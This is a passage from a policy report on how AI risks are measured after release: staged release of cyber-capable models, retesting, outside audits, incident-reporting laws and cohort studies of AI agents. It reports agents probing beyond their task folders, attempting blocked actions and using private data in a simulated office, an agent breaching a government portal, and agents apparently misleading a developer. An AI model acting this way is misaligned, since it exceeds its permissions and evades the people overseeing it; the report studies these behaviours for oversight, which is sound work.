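| Repeat testing | How ability changes with new tools, training and rivals | Works on any copy that testers can find |
| Outside audits | Whether the developer's own findings are right | Works for the model, but not for its use |
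| Research on usage data | How often use goes wrong | Covers only copies that a company runs for customers |
| Incident reporting | How many serious cases occur | Depends on whoever runs the copy |
| Cohorts of AI agents | How often ordinary work goes wrong | Works if the people running the agents volunteer |

### Releasing a model in stages

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. Instead, the company started Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations used the model to look for flaws in important software. The aim was to give defenders a head start before attackers had a similar model.

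Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. A summary of that update, daily.dev's *Project Glasswing*, adds that Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, ten times as many as with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and estimated that they contained 6,202 serious flaws. In independent checks, 90.6% of the findings examined were genuine. If that share holds for the whole list, about 5,600 are real.

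Anthropic learned that the slow part was now verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws, rather than finding them. That matters for deciding how long defenders' head start should last. Suppose defenders have 10,000 flaws to repair and fix 200 a week. In 20 weeks they will fix 4,000. Four more weeks would add 800 repairs, whereas doubling the repair rate would add 4,000 in the original 20 weeks. VulnCheck later found that maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the flaws on Anthropic's public list, which suggests that the real rate was low.

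The interval led to wider but still restricted access to the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company extended access to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners, software maintainers and the US government. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both require organisations to register before using their models that are most capable of exploiting flaws, and calls this a permanent approach.

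Project Glasswing produced good evidence about the benefits to defenders but almost none about misuse, because Anthropic had chosen users it trusted. Even with ordinary users, a small release stage can miss rare behaviour. If one person in 10,000 would misuse a model, a developer needs about 30,000 randomly chosen users for a 95% chance of including at least one such person. It is also hard to tell how many attacks the defenders' head start prevented. The attackers that Britain's cyber agency saw in the autumn were using weaknesses that defenders already knew about.

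About 20 weeks after the Mythos announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic treat its arrival as the end of the head start, although GLM-5.3 scored well below Anthropic's later Mythos 5 at building attacks.

Z.AI's own interval was much shorter. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* explains that, in between, only security partners and verified users could use the most sensitive hacking functions, under a "trusted access" programme. Subscribers could use the model for other work on Z.AI's servers, so the company had two weeks of usage logs as well as its partners' reports.

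It is hard to see what either of these changed. Z.AI concedes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", but gives no findings from the partners or the logs. The scores for finding and exploiting flaws are the same as those Z.AI announced two weeks earlier, so either the extra safety work left these abilities intact or nobody repeated the tests afterwards. KIberblick reports that GLM-5.3 does not have the permissive MIT licence that Z.AI used for GLM-5.2. The change may be a response to the risk or a commercial decision.

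Two weeks was also too short for outsiders. All the main independent results came after the weights were public.

| Tester of GLM-5.3 | Date of published results | Days after the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | 17 September | 20 |
| Anthropic | 29 September | 32 |
| Irregular, as reported by AsiaOne | 29 October | 62 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, as reported by 日本時事新聞 | 30 October | 63 |

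These dates don't show how long the tests took, because some testers may have started late. But CAISI published its assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2, 22 days after release. If CAISI had received GLM-5.3 on the day of the announcement and worked at the same speed, a delay of about three weeks would have given Z.AI at least one government's results before the company made an irreversible choice.

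Some critics think such delays miss the point, including the Lawfare columnist who expects bad actors to get dangerous models anyway. That is a reason not to rely on a delay forever, but a staged release can provide some time to prepare. An objection that is harder to answer is that the developer chooses which partners get a powerful product months before their competitors.

### Testing again when something changes

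A test result applies to one version of a model, with the tools it had at the time. Tse and colleagues propose that developers repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, the methods used after the main training, the model's architecture, its tools, its abilities as an agent or how they release it. This would narrow the evaluation gap if the tests resemble real use.

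Z.AI built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and obtained every improvement through further training. The score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 in early July, and by the end of August its measurements greatly understated what a skilled team could make from the same base model. Few outsiders have Z.AI's resources, but anyone who judges an open-weight model by its abilities on release day assumes that nobody will improve it this much.

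Even a longer time limit can change a test result. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in exploiting software flaws, Z.AI's testers gave each model two hours per task, then six. GLM-5.3 went from 105 solved tasks to 130, and Kimi K3 went from 36 to 70. GLM-5.3 therefore solved almost three times as many tasks as Kimi K3 with the shorter limit, but less than twice as many with the longer one.

Changes in other models also move the baseline for marginal risk. In June, GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. CAISI then found that Kimi K3 had overtaken it, with a score of 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3 passed both in August. A new open-weight model that scored 45% would have been well ahead of anything people could download at the start of August, but behind GLM-5.3 by the end of the month. A developer who tested it in July and published it in September would have overstated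 the added risk of the release.

A specific capability is sometimes a better trigger for a new assessment than a single score. In July, the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. The most serious outcome in that test is a model running code of its own choosing, and Kimi K3 did not achieve it in any of the 41 tasks. The best hosted models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in an average of 20 tasks. The first open-weight model to do so reliably would deserve a new assessment, whatever its overall score.

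The developer of a hosted model makes most of the important changes to it and knows when to test again. Strangers make most of the changes to an open-weight model, so its developer may not know when new tests are needed. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 lists three fine-tuned versions, 37 compressed ones and 410,074 downloads in a month. Testing the public copies needn't cost much in computing. If each run cost about $46, as it did for GLM-5.2 in AISI's simulated company network, ten runs on each of the 40 copies would cost $18,400. Specialists' time would cost more, and nobody has a clear duty to pay for it.

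Tse and colleagues say that if a model does badly in a test after release, the response must shift to everyone else involved, such as platforms that can remove copies. Defenders can also use the result to decide what to repair first, and the developer can use it before publishing the next model.

### Letting outsiders check

Outside auditors can reduce uncertainty about whether a company has tested its model properly and reported the results fairly, but how much depends on their access. An auditor who can only send requests to a model can observe its behaviour, while one with the weights can also retrain it, as an attacker might. Tse and colleagues therefore call for auditors to have full access to a model's weights and internal workings before an open release.

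After an open release, anyone with the hardware can inspect the model itself, which makes that part of an audit easier than it is for hosted models. But auditors can't inspect how people use the model, because the records are on thousands of machines or don't exist.

For hosted models, companies usually decide what outsiders see. METR's review of OpenAI's worst-case tests was useful partly because METR described the conditions attached to it. If an audit doesn't disclose any such conditions, readers can't know whether there were any.

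Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start before they know what standards to check. How much the public learns will depend on whether the auditors may test models themselves and publish unwelcome findings. The accord does not cover Z.AI or the other Chinese companies that make most of the popular open-weight models.

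Congress could go further with three major proposals that, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, giving officials a reason to demand evidence while it could still affect the decision. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see unreleased models and failed tests. None of these proposals was law as of 4 December, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At the current lag of four to seven months, open-weight developers would have caught up with today's best hosted models by then.

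Access to usage data would also help researchers estimate another unknown, the share of conversations that go wrong. For example, outside researchers could supply the error rates missing from OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning. They could read the conversations of 1,000 randomly chosen users whom the system had flagged, and estimate the share of flags that were false alarms to within about three percentage points. They would also need a much larger random sample of users whom the system had not flagged, because missed cases are rare. If they checked 10,000 such users and found no missed cases, the true share could still be 0.03%, or 240,000 of 800 million weekly users.

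That calculation also shows why the privacy objection is strong, since somebody would have to read the private conversations of 11,000 people, many of them in distress. Researchers could ask for consent, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse. They could instead work in a secure facility and take out only totals, or use anonymised summaries, though these might omit the sentence that mattered. Companies also need to hide their detection methods from attackers, but this is a better argument for restricting who sees the data than for letting the company alone decide which totals to publish.

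Some use of open-weight models is still logged. KIberblick puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle brutal, so many people will rent access from a company that runs the model for them. Tse and colleagues suggest moving monitoring and identity checks to these companies and to the platforms that distribute models. They also propose treating misuse of comparable hosted models as an indirect sign of what people do with downloaded ones.

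Both ideas rest on the assumption that visible users resemble invisible ones. Suppose hosting companies handle 80% of requests to an open-weight model and find misuse in one request in 10,000. If misuse is 20 times as common among the private 20%, the overall rate is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 in 10,000,

nearly five times the rate in the logs. Since people with something to hide have more reason to use a private copy, the error will probably be in this direction.

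Researchers who test a hosted model without an invitation can lose their accounts, even if they are careful, because trying to get past safeguards usually breaks the provider's terms of use. A *safe harbour* is a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign should not retaliate against independent evaluators who meet such conditions. But it is hard to tell a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one, as the spies who used Claude Code in 2025 did. Requiring researchers to register before testing would help, but it would give the company some control over who tests. Testers of open weights have no account to lose. A company's promise can't protect any tester from criminal law, such as the laws on child abuse imagery.

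### Duties to report serious incidents

Governments can also require companies to report harm, so that evidence depends less on journalists and voluntary disclosure. California, New York and the European Union have passed such rules for developers of the most powerful models.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same threshold, for large developers | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
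| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California's SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of these, theft or alteration of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if somebody dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's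 amended law takes largely the same approach.

On a plain reading, most of the agent incidents of 2026 would fall outside this definition. An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal, but nobody was reported hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face might qualify as deception, depending on what the agents did to mislead OpenAI and how much danger that showed. Yet analysts learned more about what agents can do from these cases than from any other events that year. The Australian government heard about the Medicare breach about three months late.

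The European rules are broader. The code of practice gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Initial reports can be incomplete because the deadlines are short. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, so slow detection can delay a report by months without breaking any rule.

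Researchers can't yet use the incident reports required by California's SB 53 to estimate how often incidents happen. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of the reports it receives, but only from 1 January 2027. The law keeps the reports themselves out of public records to protect trade secrets and security. Summaries that omit the company and the model will make it hard to compare open-weight with hosted systems, or to tell whether one event appears twice. SB 53 also protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, which provides some check on what companies choose to report.

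Elsewhere, there is often no incident-reporting system to draw on. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used public information to assess how well prepared 24 countries were as of 31 August. At most seven (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Near misses deserve more attention than these laws give them, because serious accidents are too rare to show a trend quickly. If a regulator receives two reports of serious harm in a year, the underlying yearly average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7. If it also receives 60 reports of near misses, their average is probably between 46 and 77. A 50% increase would be detectable in the near-miss count but not in the count of serious harm. However, companies with good detection systems would report the most near misses and look the most dangerous,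 unless the regulator also knew how much work their agents had done.

Open-weight models expose two further gaps. One is the threshold. OpenAI's model card gives 2.1 million processor-hours for training gpt-oss-120b. Even if every processor had run without a pause at about its rated top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total would have been

2.1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴,

less than a tenth of California's threshold. A high threshold spares small developers the cost of compliance, which is a reasonable aim, but it also excludes one of the most downloaded American open-weight models.

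The other gap is that a developer can't report an accident on a stranger's computer unless somebody tells it. Under the European rules, according to Tse and colleagues, anyone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. That may cover a company that sells an adapted model, but it won't produce reports from a criminal group, or from a clinic that runs an unmodified copy and doesn't know the developer would want to hear about a mistake.

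### Following agents as they work

Incident reports count failures but not the work that went well. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) borrow a remedy from epidemiology, the *cohort study*. In the 1970s American researchers enrolled more than 100,000 nurses, asked them about habits such as smoking and recorded who later had a stroke. The researchers could calculate rates because they knew how many nurses they were following. They had also recorded habits first, so they could see which ones preceded disease.

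Jiang and Colditz treat each AI agent as a member of a cohort, with the underlying model in place of a person's genes and the number of completed tasks in place of age. In their first study, 200 agents, built on nine models, each worked through the same 18 tasks in a simulated office. The researchers told every agent which files it needed but didn't forbid it to open the others. They counted opening an unneeded file as curiosity. They counted it as probing if an agent searched outside the task folder, tried something the system blocked or used private information it had found.

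| In 3,600 tasks | Curiosity | Probing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 23% | 18% |
| Share of agents that did it at least once | 55% | 36% |
| Change as agents completed more tasks | Fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the rest | Stayed at 17% to 19% |

Only 72 agents ever probed, but they did so in 641 tasks, an average of nearly nine of the 18 tasks each agent had. The 18% average rate across all agents would badly mislead a company that deployed one of these 72.

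Jiang and Colditz adjusted for the model, the task and how far the agent had got, and found that the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high if the agent had already shown curiosity in that task (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). If curiosity causes probing, preventing it would avoid about a quarter of the probing (range 5% to 38%). That is a big assumption, because something in the course of a task, such as an early error message, could make an agent both open extra files and search beyond them. A randomised experiment that hid the unneeded files from half the agents would test more directly whether curiosity causes probing.

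A second study followed 106 agents through 20 data-analysis tasks each. They gave a wrong answer or none in 30% of the tasks, and agents that had checked their data more often on earlier tasks made somewhat fewer errors on the next one. When two agents with the same underlying model attempted the same task, one succeeded and the other failed in 19% of pairs. A single trial of a model on a task is therefore weak evidence of how its copies will perform. The agents also checked their data in 83% of the first ten tasks but only 68% of the last ten, and a short test before release would miss this decline.

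Jiang and Colditz present these results as a demonstration of the method and don't claim that deployed agents behave the same way at the same rates. A simulated office has no customers or live systems. The method is also much better suited to studying common behaviour than rare disasters. If something happens once in a million tasks, researchers would have to follow ten million tasks to expect ten cases.

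Researchers can only measure how often companies using AI agents have serious incidents by studying real deployments. They could enrol companies when they start using agents, agree with them on what to record, and collect the logs for a year. Researchers would need to protect the privacy of the companies' customers and might need to pay small firms for the extra work. Dropouts could also distort the results. If 20 of 1,000 companies had a serious incident and half of those left the study without reporting it, researchers would find a rate of about 1% instead of 2%.

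Such a study would not need the developer's cooperation, because the company running the agents keeps the records. It could therefore include open-weight models on private servers, whose use providers don't log, and compare their accident rate with that of hosted models doing similar work. It would not measure fraud or sabotage, since people who use models for those purposes would not enrol.
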